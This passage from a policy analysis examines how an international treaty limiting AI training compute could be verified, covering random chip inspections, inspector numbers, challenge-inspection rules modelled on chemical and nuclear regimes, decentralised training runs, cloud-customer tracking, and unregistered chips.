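Since early snapshots prove nothing, the guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the example. To get the same guarantee for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the Verifier has to set H at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and carry out about 150 inspections a year for a 90 percent chance.

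More inspections can partly make up for less frequent snapshots. If the chips saved a tenth as many snapshots, the Verifier would need about 280 inspections a year instead of 75. That might be worthwhile if saving snapshots slows training, since a few hundred inspections cost far less than a delay on thousands of chips.

### Slower and faster runs

A state would barely reduce its chance of being caught by using fewer chips for longer. If it spread the run over two years, it would need half as many chips, and each inspection would be about half as likely to find one of them. But the Verifier would carry out twice as many inspections during the run, so in the example the chance of detection would fall only from 90 to 89.8 percent. Shavit finds that even a run 100 times longer reduces the chance by less than 5 percent.

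A violator who uses more chips for less time makes inspectors more likely to find a snapshot, because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

Speed matters if the Verifier wants to stop the run before it finishes. The invented state could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days on all its chips, so a monthly inspection might come too late. Shavit suggests a lower threshold and continuous sampling. If inspectors checked two random chips every five days, they would have about a 96 percent chance of finding a snapshot from the second half of this run by day 25. This assumes they get each result immediately, which is optimistic if they have to transport the chips or re-run part of a transcript.

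A snapshot from the second half would show that an undeclared run was more than halfway to the limit of 10^26 FLOP. This would not yet prove that the state had broken the limit, but it would mean that the state's Declaration was false and give the Verifier a reason to act.

### Drawing the sample

The Verifier should draw the sample of chips at the end of a monitoring period, because a state that knew earlier which chips would be inspected could keep them out of a forbidden training run.

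The Prover also needs protection, because a Verifier could claim to choose at random while steering inspectors towards servers it wanted to see. The two sides can prevent this by choosing the chip jointly. Each picks a number from 0 to 99,999, combines it with a secret random value to prevent guessing, and gives the other a hash of the two. Then both reveal their numbers and add them. If the Verifier picked 61,204 and the Prover 57,911, the sum is 119,115. They drop the first digit and inspect chip 19,115 in the Register. As long as one side picked its number at random, the other can't control the result.

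### How many inspectors the world would need

In 2023, Shavit estimated the staff needed to monitor the world's AI chips. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a Verifier that wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. That would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, the Verifier needs about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

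Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about twice the number Shavit assumed. The inspection workload also depends on chip speed, because a state needs fewer chips for the same run if they are faster. The table applies Shavit's formula to Epoch's count, with 1,000 inspections per inspector, under two assumptions about speed.

| Run to catch | Inspectors if the average chip matches an H100 | Inspectors if it is three times as fast |
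|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 15 | 46 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 154 | 463 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,540 | 4,630 |

Random sampling would take a few dozen inspectors for a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The two MIRI drafts would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and at that level random sampling would take several times as many inspectors as the IAEA has. This is probably one reason why both drafts rely on a continuous presence at declared sites instead.

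The table counts only people who examine chips, not lawyers, managers or the engineers who check transcripts. It also assumes that every chip has the logging firmware, which no chip had in December 2026.

### Inspecting one chip

Shavit describes three steps for each sampled chip:

1. The inspector checks that the chip's serial number matches the one the Verifier requested. The number is often burned into the chip, so that inspectors can read it both physically and through software. A match shows that the Prover still has the chip and hasn't secretly sold it.
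2. The inspector reads the snapshot hashes from the chip's log. The Verifier later compares them with the training transcripts that the Prover has reported.
3. The inspector looks for signs that someone has tampered with the logging, including the part that checks firmware signatures.

Inspectors can examine the sampled chips at the data centre or at a neutral place. Visits make sense if several sampled chips are at the same site, but six random chips from the invented state will usually be at five or six different sites. The Prover may also prefer not to let foreigners in. AI chips sit in servers that are easy to remove, so the Prover could take out the storage drives and send the rest of each server to the neutral place.

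Sending 75 eight-chip servers a year to a neutral laboratory would idle 600 chips for a week each. At $2 per chip-hour, the lost computing time would cost about $200,000 a year, while the state's chips are worth about $3 billion. The laboratory could also have X-ray machines and microscopes that inspectors can't easily carry around. However, inspectors there can't see how the chips were connected or whether the seals and meters around them were intact.

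Broken chips are a problem for this procedure. If 2 percent of an honest owner's chips were too damaged to show their logs, a sample of 75 would include one or two of them. If the invented state disabled the logs on all 3,170 chips in a forbidden run and claimed the chips were broken, the sample would contain only two or three more, which could easily be chance. Inspectors therefore shouldn't excuse a chip just because it is broken. They could open it to look for tampering and compare its record with the hashes that the Verifier already holds.

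The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every tampered chip. If they recognised only half, they would need a sample about twice as large. If the state had found an attack that leaves no trace, no sample would be large enough.

### Who can order a visit on suspicion

A challenge inspection usually begins when one state asks for a visit to a suspected site in another. The suspected state and its friends will often want to block the visit, so the rules on who can approve or block it matter a great deal.

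MIRI's two drafts differ on who must approve a challenge inspection. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, approval takes a majority of a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the council begins with only the United States and China, and both have to agree, so either could block any challenge inspection on its own territory. The later draft includes two measures meant to compensate for this. The two powers would carry out independent verification, with access to all the information the technical body has, and inspectors from both would be present at approved training runs. Neither measure gives one power the right to enter a suspicious building on the other's territory.

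The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it (OPCW, *Executive Council*). The council has 41 members, so a suspected state needs 31 votes within 12 hours to block an inspection.

The IAEA has two further procedures, complementary access and special inspections. Complementary access lets inspectors visit places beyond those they routinely check, mainly to look for undeclared nuclear material. It applies only in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Special inspections are rarer and are used when routine inspections and the state's explanations do not give the IAEA enough information to meet its responsibilities.

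| Procedure | Who decides | How soon inspectors get access | Limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Majority of a 15-member council | 24 hours after the agency calls for the visit | 20 a year per state |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Consensus of a council that starts with the United States and China | 24 hours after the council calls for the visit | 20 a year per state |
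| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state, unless three quarters of the council object | Up to 120 hours after notice of the visit | None |
| IAEA complementary access | IAEA | Usually 24 hours after notice, 2 hours at a site inspectors are already visiting | None, but not as a mechanical routine |
| IAEA special inspection | IAEA after consulting the state, with its board able to insist | Depends on the consultations | None |

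For AI chips, the convention's voting rule seems better than either MIRI version for reaching a great power's hidden site, but it is also the easiest to abuse. A state could demand visits to a rival's best laboratories just to disrupt them or gather information. The cap of 20 inspections a year limits this, but the suspected state could put large cooling units on 20 ordinary warehouses and wait for its rival to use up the year's inspections. The council can change the cap, though in the later draft this again takes consensus.

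Both drafts set a deadline for access but none for the council's vote on the inspection. A state with an ally on the council could gain more time from a long debate than from the 24-hour access deadline.

### A right that states hardly use

No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. A 2003 review conference still asked the OPCW's secretariat to maintain "a high standard of readiness" for one, and a 2008 conference repeated the request (OPCW, 2025).

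In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets.

States have continued to choose methods other than challenge inspections. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, the United Kingdom asked the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical weapons use in Ukraine and called on Sudan to finish a national investigation of similar allegations. Both cases concern the use of weapons, for which the convention has a separate kind of investigation, so they may not be a fair test of challenge inspections.

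A government might hesitate to request an inspection because the request is a public accusation. It has to give its reasons, which may endanger a spy. If inspectors then find nothing, the government looks foolish and may face a similar request in return. The right to request inspections may still deter some cheating, since a state can't rule out that another will use it, but evidence for this is hard to get.

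The IAEA's experience with special inspections isn't much more encouraging. In 1993, relying partly on intelligence from member states, it asked to visit two undeclared sites in North Korea that it thought held nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Complementary access has become a normal part of the IAEA's work, probably because a visit doesn't imply an accusation. Similarly, the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year, and neither had to claim that the other was cheating.

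An AI agreement could copy this by requiring the Verifier to make a small number of short-notice visits each year. Some could go to sites with an unexplained anomaly and others to sites chosen at random, without the Verifier saying which were which. A visit to a suspicious building would then attract less attention, and the inspectors would get practice. The agreement would still need challenge inspections for the occasional case in which a rival has strong evidence but the Verifier doesn't want to act.

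### The timetable of a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the procedure in unusual detail, in the annex reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. For an undeclared site, the maximum times are:

1. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at an airport or other point of entry.
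2. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival.
3. If the two sides disagree about where the boundary of the site should run, they can negotiate for another 72 hours. After that, the inspected state's proposal applies, but it must include the whole area that the accuser asked to inspect.
4. The inspectors must get access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

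With the minimum notice, the state therefore has up to 120 hours before it must give inspectors access. The invented state's chips could do about 17 percent of a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Most declared facilities have to open sooner, because inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours of their arrival and can enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

The 24 hours in MIRI's drafts suit AI better. *If Anyone Builds It* also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. This wouldn't help with a hidden site in the mountains, and the drafts don't explain how inspectors would reach such a site in time. The most practical solution might be to send inspectors who are already in the country to monitor declared sites.

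Under the convention, inspectors may also use their own positioning equipment and compare local landmarks with a map to check that the state has taken them to the right place. Data centres often look alike, so an AI agreement would need the same rule.

The rules on who may inspect would be harder to transfer. The convention bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state from the team, though the accuser can propose an observer. If the two states were the United States and China, this would exclude a large share of the people who understand AI chips. MIRI's drafts instead require both states to approve the inspectors. The parties would have to agree on a list in advance, because otherwise the accused state could keep rejecting names until the 24 hours had passed.

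### Managed access

A suspected building may contain secrets that have nothing to do with the suspicion. Managed access lets the inspected state hide them while inspectors look for what they came to find. Under the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the state may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays and equipment
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals are present
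- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a sensitive area

The state must make "every reasonable effort" to show in some other way that any object or room it hides is unrelated to a violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the entrance. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep material that proves irrelevant.

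Several of these measures would work unchanged in a data centre, but logging off the computers would not, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers rather than mainly tanks and pipes, as in a chemical plant. An AI agreement would have to specify which parts of a computer stay visible. Inspectors could, for instance, read each chip's serial number, signed attestation and snapshot hashes, while the model, the data and the screens stayed hidden. They would examine the records more closely only in a jointly guarded cluster.

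Choosing rooms at random also works less well than choosing chips at random. Suppose a military complex has 40 closed rooms and inspectors may choose eight. If the state has hidden chips in four of the rooms, the inspectors have a 61 percent chance of finding at least one of those rooms. But a sensible state would put all the chips in a single room, which would reduce the chance to 20 percent.

Inspectors can improve those odds without looking inside. A room with 5,000 H100s needs about 5 megawatts, as much as thousands of homes, and gives off the same amount of heat. The convention lets inspectors use monitoring instruments in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. In an AI inspection, thermal cameras and power meters could do much of the monitoring. If one of the 40 rooms has cables and cooling pipes for 5 megawatts, inspectors can ask the state to open it or explain what needs so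 much power.

The state could switch the chips off before the inspectors arrive, leaving no heat to measure, but the cables and pipes would still be there.

### What can disappear in a day

The easiest evidence to remove is the model. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which someone can carry out on a pocket-sized drive or send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. The owner can then erase the local copy, which takes seconds if the disks were encrypted, because only the key has to be deleted. Even MIRI's 24 hours would leave more than enough time for this, so inspectors of a hidden site should expect to find chips at best, not the model trained on them.

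Chips take longer to move, but perhaps not long enough. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so 5,000 chips in their servers weigh about 80 tonnes. If two workers need half an hour to remove each server, a team of about 26 could empty the hall in 24 hours of continuous work, and a few large lorries could carry the servers away. This rough estimate assumes that the state has prepared for the job.

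Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, vehicles might have time to leave a site unnoticed before an inspection. The inspected state must start recording vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors enter the country. That deadline may fall 24 hours after the state learned the site's location. The state may keep these records itself until the inspectors reach the site. Even after they arrive, the inspectors can't search people or private cars leaving the site.

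MIRI's drafts are stricter, allowing officials to watch the site from the moment of the call and inspect any person or vehicle that leaves. This requires someone to be at the gate almost immediately, which is another reason to have inspectors in the country already. Satellite images could provide part of the monitoring until inspectors arrive, by showing whether there is a line of lorries outside a supposed warehouse.

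The table gives rough, illustrative times for a hidden site of 5,000 H100s.

| Evidence | Time to remove it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model, data and code | Minutes | Copies elsewhere, hashes in the chips' logs |
| Chips and servers | About a day | Empty racks, records of purchase and transport |
| Cooling and power equipment | Weeks | Foundations, cable ducts, the connection to the grid |
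| Satellite images and foreign suppliers' records | Out of the state's reach | The images and records themselves |
| Staff who know about the site | Hard to silence completely | Their testimony |

Chips at a hidden site may well have no useful log, since the state would prefer chips without the logging firmware. But if inspectors find even one abandoned chip, the manufacturer can use its serial number to tell them who first bought it, and they can trace the chip from there.

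Nuclear and chemical inspectors have an advantage over inspectors of AI compute because the materials they look for leave traces. In 2008, IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at a site in Syria where Israel had destroyed a building the year before, even though Syria had since cleared the ground. A forbidden training run leaves no such residue, so inspectors could not detect one by taking swabs in an empty data hall.

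But equipment and paperwork can survive for a long time. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities began helping the OPCW find what their predecessors had hidden. Between March 2025 and March 2026, inspectors visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents, according to a briefing transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). OPCW (2026) reports that in January 2026 they found items at a military base that Syria had never declared, including large storage containers. The OPCW had asked the authorities to leave the items in place until it was safe to visit.

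These discoveries came only after a change of government, and inspectors can't count on one. A state that is still hiding something will use any delay to remove evidence. Finding a building with a 5-megawatt power connection, new cooling units and rows of empty racks doesn't prove that a forbidden run took place there. The owner may have run out of money before buying any chips, but should then be able to produce the contracts, and the electricity company can confirm whether the building ever used the power.

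## Auditing chips spread over many sites and owners

Inspectors can recognise a hidden hall of 5,000 chips by its 5-megawatt power connection, but sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts and fit into two servers in a back room. A regime that monitors only large buildings would miss that room. A Verifier that knew where every such room was would still have to find out which of them held chips running the same job.

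Scattered chips cause four problems, and each needs different evidence.

| Problem | Example | What the Verifier has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Many small sites | 500 offices with 16 chips each | Whether it knows all the sites |
| One job across distant sites | Five of the invented state's 20 sites train one model | Whether separate records belong to the same run |
| One customer, several cloud providers | A company rents 2,000 chips from each of four firms | Who the customer is and what the rentals add up to |
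| Chips outside any register | Old, consumer or domestically made chips | Whether they exist, and where |

### How small a cluster has to count

At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, one H100 does about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's two drafts allow, therefore takes about 80 chips running for a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000. Both drafts leave stocks of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so five stocks of that size could together complete the smaller run in a year, and 500 could complete the larger one.

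Other proposals set different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight proposals they reviewed give numbers, and three of those include a size above which a cluster needs monitoring or a licence. That size is 16 H100s in MIRI's proposal, 10^17 FLOP a second (about 100 H100s) in Miotti's and 10^18 (about 1,000) in Aguirre's. The last row of the table adds the size at which satellites become reliable.

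| Largest unmonitored site | Time for one site to reach 10^24 FLOP | Sites needed for 10^26 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 500 |
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 80 |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 |

The higher limits make more sense than they seem to here, because Miotti and Aguirre would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. A single site would need about 800 years to reach that threshold if it stayed just under Miotti's size limit, or about 80 years if it stayed just under Aguirre's. But if a treaty combined MIRI's training ban with Aguirre's size limit, any owner of 1,000 chips could break the ban within a month without being monitored.

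*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that 16 H100s would take two years, rather than five, to reach 10^24 FLOP, because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. It considers a two-year run impractical enough to deter people, but acknowledges that finding all clusters of this size would be hard and that the limit might have to drop to eight chips.

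Better algorithms would require a still lower limit. The agreement cites an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same protection. This is MIRI's main argument for restricting research as well as chips, and it applies to any regime that relies on a size limit.

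### Moving chips into fewer buildings

MIRI's drafts allow small stocks of chips to stay where they are, provided the owners do not combine or network them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for forbidden training.

*If Anyone Builds It* treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exempt, but three are not. Five offices with 16 chips each that trained one model over slow connections would count as a single cluster of 80, which the state would have to declare. The definition therefore covers this case, but an inspector at one office would see only 16 chips and nothing illegal.

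Every cluster above the limit has to be housed in a declared building. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are and have monitoring equipment installed. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move. Their owners would still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, and governments could offer cheap electricity or buy the chips. The hypothetical state's sites, with 5,000 chips each, fall between these two groups, but the technical body could still order the state to merge them if there were too many to monitor.

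The agreement gives states 120 days to find and consolidate all their clusters. Its own appendix expects the search to take much longer:

| Clusters larger than | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 | Year 2 |

Most computing capacity is in a small number of large buildings, so the early stages would cover most chips. The remaining chips matter more if the training limit is low. Missing a few hundred clusters of 16 chips is tolerable with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but missing five is too many with a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

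Consolidation also carries a military risk. According to the agreement, concentrated chips are easier to watch and to strike in a crisis, which is an advantage because it deters cheating. A state that fears an attack is unlikely to agree, and could have a reason other than cheating to prefer many small sites.

### Training over ordinary internet links

Small sites are a concern mainly because they can work together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways they might do so. A large company can link its own distant data centres, or a community can train a model over the internet.

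The company's version is closer to the hypothetical state with its 20 sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the example of a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Buildings of that size are easy to find and would be in the Register, so the Verifier mainly has to recognise the joint run in their logs.

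Community training uses much slower connections. In ordinary training, copies of the model exchange gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years over typical home connections. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of what changed. One experiment went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

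The table lists four of the largest published runs. The FLOP figures assume six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, a common rule of thumb.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 participants with eight H100s each |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only |
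| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 contributors at a time, at least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

All four runs exceed 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's drafts require a report. Covenant-72B reached almost half of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the drafts would ban a run. All four runs used less than 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

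Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that their chips computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model, was 82 percent. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on a standard test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained centrally on almost twice as much data. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

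A B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so eight of them equal about 18 H100-equivalents. Each contributor to Covenant-72B would therefore have been in MIRI's register on its own, but most contributors to Pluralis-8B would not. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe training it in 40 days on machines that could join or leave at any time. Each machine with a GPU held only one of seven parts of the model. The system processed 63 percent as much data per unit of computing capacity as a central cluster of H100s. Their figures imply a combined peak of only about 40 H100-equivalents. At that pace, the group would have needed more than three years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

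Training spread over many sites can use compute inefficiently even when the chips are busy. Epoch AI notes that with one of these methods, going from one site to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extends the trend to 10,000 sites, which would need about six times the FLOP of a central cluster for the same quality. On the same rough trend, a 10^26 FLOP run across 500 offices would produce a model about as good as a central run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP limit would treat the two runs very differently, although they might be similarly dangerous.

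Epoch AI thinks that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but that those backing it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The largest internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but they started a thousand times smaller. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money invested in it as in Bitcoin's hardware could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

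That range is too wide to base a treaty on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that nobody has clear measurements of how the cost changes as models get larger and sites are further apart. The published runs also provide little evidence about secrecy, because their organizers recruited strangers in public. A state would not have to recruit anyone, but it would also have better options than consumer GPUs.

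*The Closing Window* (2026) lists several responses in case it becomes possible to train dangerous models on permitted clusters. States could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of model they can hold. This should work better against runs like Covenant-72B, where every contributor held the whole model, than against Pluralis-8B. States could also lower the limit on cluster size, but this would require more intrusive tracking. Internet providers could look for suspicious transfer patterns, or intelligence agencies could search for such runs directly. Competent adversaries might fool the internet providers, as *The Closing Window* concedes, and a state adversary may also own them.

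### Customers and cloud providers

A customer can assemble a large cluster by renting all of its chips. Cloud providers already record most of what a Verifier would want to know about such a cluster. According to Ansari, their billing systems hold the chip type, chip-hours used, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. But each provider sees only its own customers, and the records leave out companies that run their own chips.

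Several proposals would have cloud providers verify who their customers are, as banks must. Providers would identify each customer's real owners and key staff, and ask what the computing is for. A 2023 US executive order required identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers. It also introduced reporting on clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively possible, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if customers tried to deceive the providers.

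The US government has also approached remote access through export controls. Ansari mentions proposed rules to restrict cloud services that would let barred parties rent the computing power they can't buy as chips, and Nvidia now makes some foreign cloud providers use its tracking software. These measures fit a policy of keeping chips from particular users. A treaty with a FLOP limit would also have to cover customers not restricted by export rules, such as an American company that rents in Virginia. Providers would need to know how much computing power these customers have used in total, which no single provider can determine.

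MIRI's agreement is less strict about foreign customers than US policy is. It would let users in non-member states rent chips in member states, because those chips would be monitored anyway, but it mentions banning such rentals as an option.

### What shared logs could reveal

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider counts a customer's chip-hours and issues warnings at set fractions of a legal limit. The provider doesn't need to see the customer's data or code.

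A run at the limit of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Suppose a company rents 2,000 H100s from each of four providers for a year, and each provider has to warn the Verifier when it has supplied the company with half the limit. Each will supply only a quarter of the limit over the year, so none will send a warning. If the providers send their counts to a common register, the combined total will reach half the limit after six months.

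This works only if the register shows that the four customers have the same owner. They may be subsidiaries with different names, so providers would have to report the real owner, using an identifier that is the same in every country. Cryptographic methods can find customers that appear on two providers' lists without revealing the rest of either list, which should make competing providers more willing to take part. But these methods can't match a customer who gave the two providers different false identities.

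Inspectors can also use the timing of network traffic to look for linked sites, which doesn't depend on names. Sites that train one model together have to exchange updates, and in Covenant-72B they did so roughly every 21 minutes. If two data centres send bursts of traffic at the same moments for days, they are probably connected. The connection may be innocent, since a company's backups also run on a schedule, so a match is a reason to ask for the training transcripts.

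The transcripts could show whether sites with different owners are part of the same training run. After each exchange, all the sites in a run like Covenant-72B hold the same weights. If every owner had to deposit hashes of its full checkpoints, saved in a common format, matching hashes from different owners would be very strong evidence of a joint run. Runs that split the model among sites, as Pluralis-8B did, would need a different comparison because the parts differ.

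Ansari notes that software for recognising training is less accurate when the work is spread over several providers, so the Verifier would need more detailed data where there are the most owners. A combined register of who rents how much computing, from whom and when would also be very useful to competitors and spies. To reduce that risk, the register could hold running totals under coded identifiers, with names disclosed only after a total passes the agreed threshold.

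A provider may also help a customer cheat, since it earns money from the rental. Matching records across companies gives some protection against this, as long as the companies don't all answer to the same government. A state could order every provider on its territory to omit the same customer from its records. The Verifier would then need evidence from abroad, such as another country's sales records or the traffic that crosses the border.

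### What it would cost to audit many sites

If the invented state put its 100,000 chips in 6,250 rooms of 16 instead of 20 buildings of 5,000, a team that inspected one room each working day would take 25 years to see them all. Twenty-five teams could do it in one year, but they would spend most of their time travelling. The 12-hour limit that MIRI's drafts suggest for reaching a cluster from an airport would also be much harder to meet.

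Small sites also have more varied hardware. Avraham and colleagues found in smaller experiments that training tolerates machines whose speeds differ by a factor of ten. Varied hardware is a bigger problem for auditing. To re-run a job exactly when it used eight types of chip, auditors need eight sets of reference equipment or accurate imitations, and the oldest types may have no usable attestation.

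Chips fail often. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by faulty GPUs or memory. At that rate, the invented state would have about 47 interruptions a day across all its sites. A room with 16 chips would have fewer than three a year, but its owner probably has no spare parts and nobody on duty at night. MIRI's drafts require 14 days' notice before moving a chip, which would inconvenience a large data centre but could close a small one for two weeks.

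Machines also join and leave runs for reasons other than faults. The 40-day Pluralis-8B run had 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A Verifier that sent a query whenever a chip left a declared run would have sent about 15 a day, for a run of modest size. Unreliable links cause similar trouble. It would help if chips stored their log entries and delivered them later. The agreement could give small sites several days to do so, since a site with 16 chips can't do much damage on its own in that time.

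If several customers share a server, the chip's owner can't produce a training transcript, because the customers have the data and the code. By the time the Verifier asks, a customer may have cancelled its account. The treaty could require providers to collect an encrypted copy of the transcript before they rent out large numbers of chips, with the customer keeping the key. It would then have to specify who is at fault if the customer disappears with the key.

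Small operators would bear the highest cost per chip. The retrofit design's cost limit is 10 percent of the hardware's value, and ideally 1 percent. For 16 H100s worth $500,000, that is $50,000, and ideally $5,000. A visit by two foreign inspectors alone might use up the $5,000. A university department with that many chips would be better off moving them to a monitored data centre, which is what MIRI intends in its drafts.

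### States that pool their chips

Owners can also cooperate deliberately. If the Verifier calculated the necessary inspections for each owner separately, it would conclude that an owner of 16 chips can't do a run of 10^26 FLOP and needs no inspections, even if 500 such owners were doing the run together. It would conclude the same about each of two allied states with 4,000 chips each.

Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as a single stock. With Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, treated as H100s at 40 percent utilisation, about 6,200 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP. About 30 of those inspections would take place in the invented state, as many as if the Verifier had sampled that state alone. Any one room of 16 chips would be inspected about once in 200 years on average. A run spread across all 500 rooms would still have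 a 90 percent chance of being caught, because the inspectors need to find only one participating chip.

Sampling chips for inspection works well when the threshold is high, but for a run of 10^24 FLOP the number of inspections rises to about 620,000 a year. The method also depends on chips that save weight snapshots, which consumer GPUs don't do, and on owners who admit the inspectors. The sample would not include chips in states outside the agreement.

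The agreement would have to count FLOP per model. Otherwise, two states could each report half of a joint run and both stay below the limit. An honest transcript would reveal the joint run, since it has to include the updates from the partner's chips. If one state handed over such a transcript and the other denied taking part, the Verifier would at least know where to investigate next.

### Chips that nobody has registered

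The Register will never be complete, because some chips are smuggled. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. It proposes searching for such chips through sales records, repair shops and staged purchases by the police. These methods are suited to finding chips held by private owners, but they are of little use against a government that has bought smuggled chips itself, since its own police would run the search.

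Old chips become less of a problem each year, because they break and newer ones outperform them. Governments could also buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them. But MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast AI chips wear out, so the Verifier could not assume that missing chips had stopped working.

There are far too many consumer GPUs to register. Under the agreement, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips above one H100-equivalent, and need not monitor sales of weaker ones. Pluralis-8B suggests this is tolerable for now, because hundreds of such machines achieved so little together. Someone could also buy gaming GPUs in bulk and modify them for AI, but MIRI thinks purchases on that scale would be very easy to notice.

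Domestically made chips are the most worrying for an agreement between great powers, because a state that designs, makes and installs its own chips leaves no foreign sales record. MIRI would put cameras in the factories and have inspectors count components at successive stages of production, including defective parts that should be discarded. This could work well for chips made after the agreement begins. For those made earlier, the Verifier would rely on the manufacturer's books and whatever foreign intelligence services had collected.

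### Whether a large hidden project could last

MIRI's technical governance team has replied to critics who expect states to cheat with secret projects. It thinks inspectors could find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. The undetected stock would shrink as chips failed, and the narrow supply chain would make them hard to replace.

The other half of MIRI's case concerns researchers. MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important ones stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present speed. A Verifier could keep track of 500 people, and embedded auditors could watch their former employers, much as resident government inspectors watch US nuclear plants. MIRI also expects leaders who fear extinction to threaten severe punishment, up to destroying a cheater's data centres, and to spend billions on better checks if the existing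 ones prove too weak.

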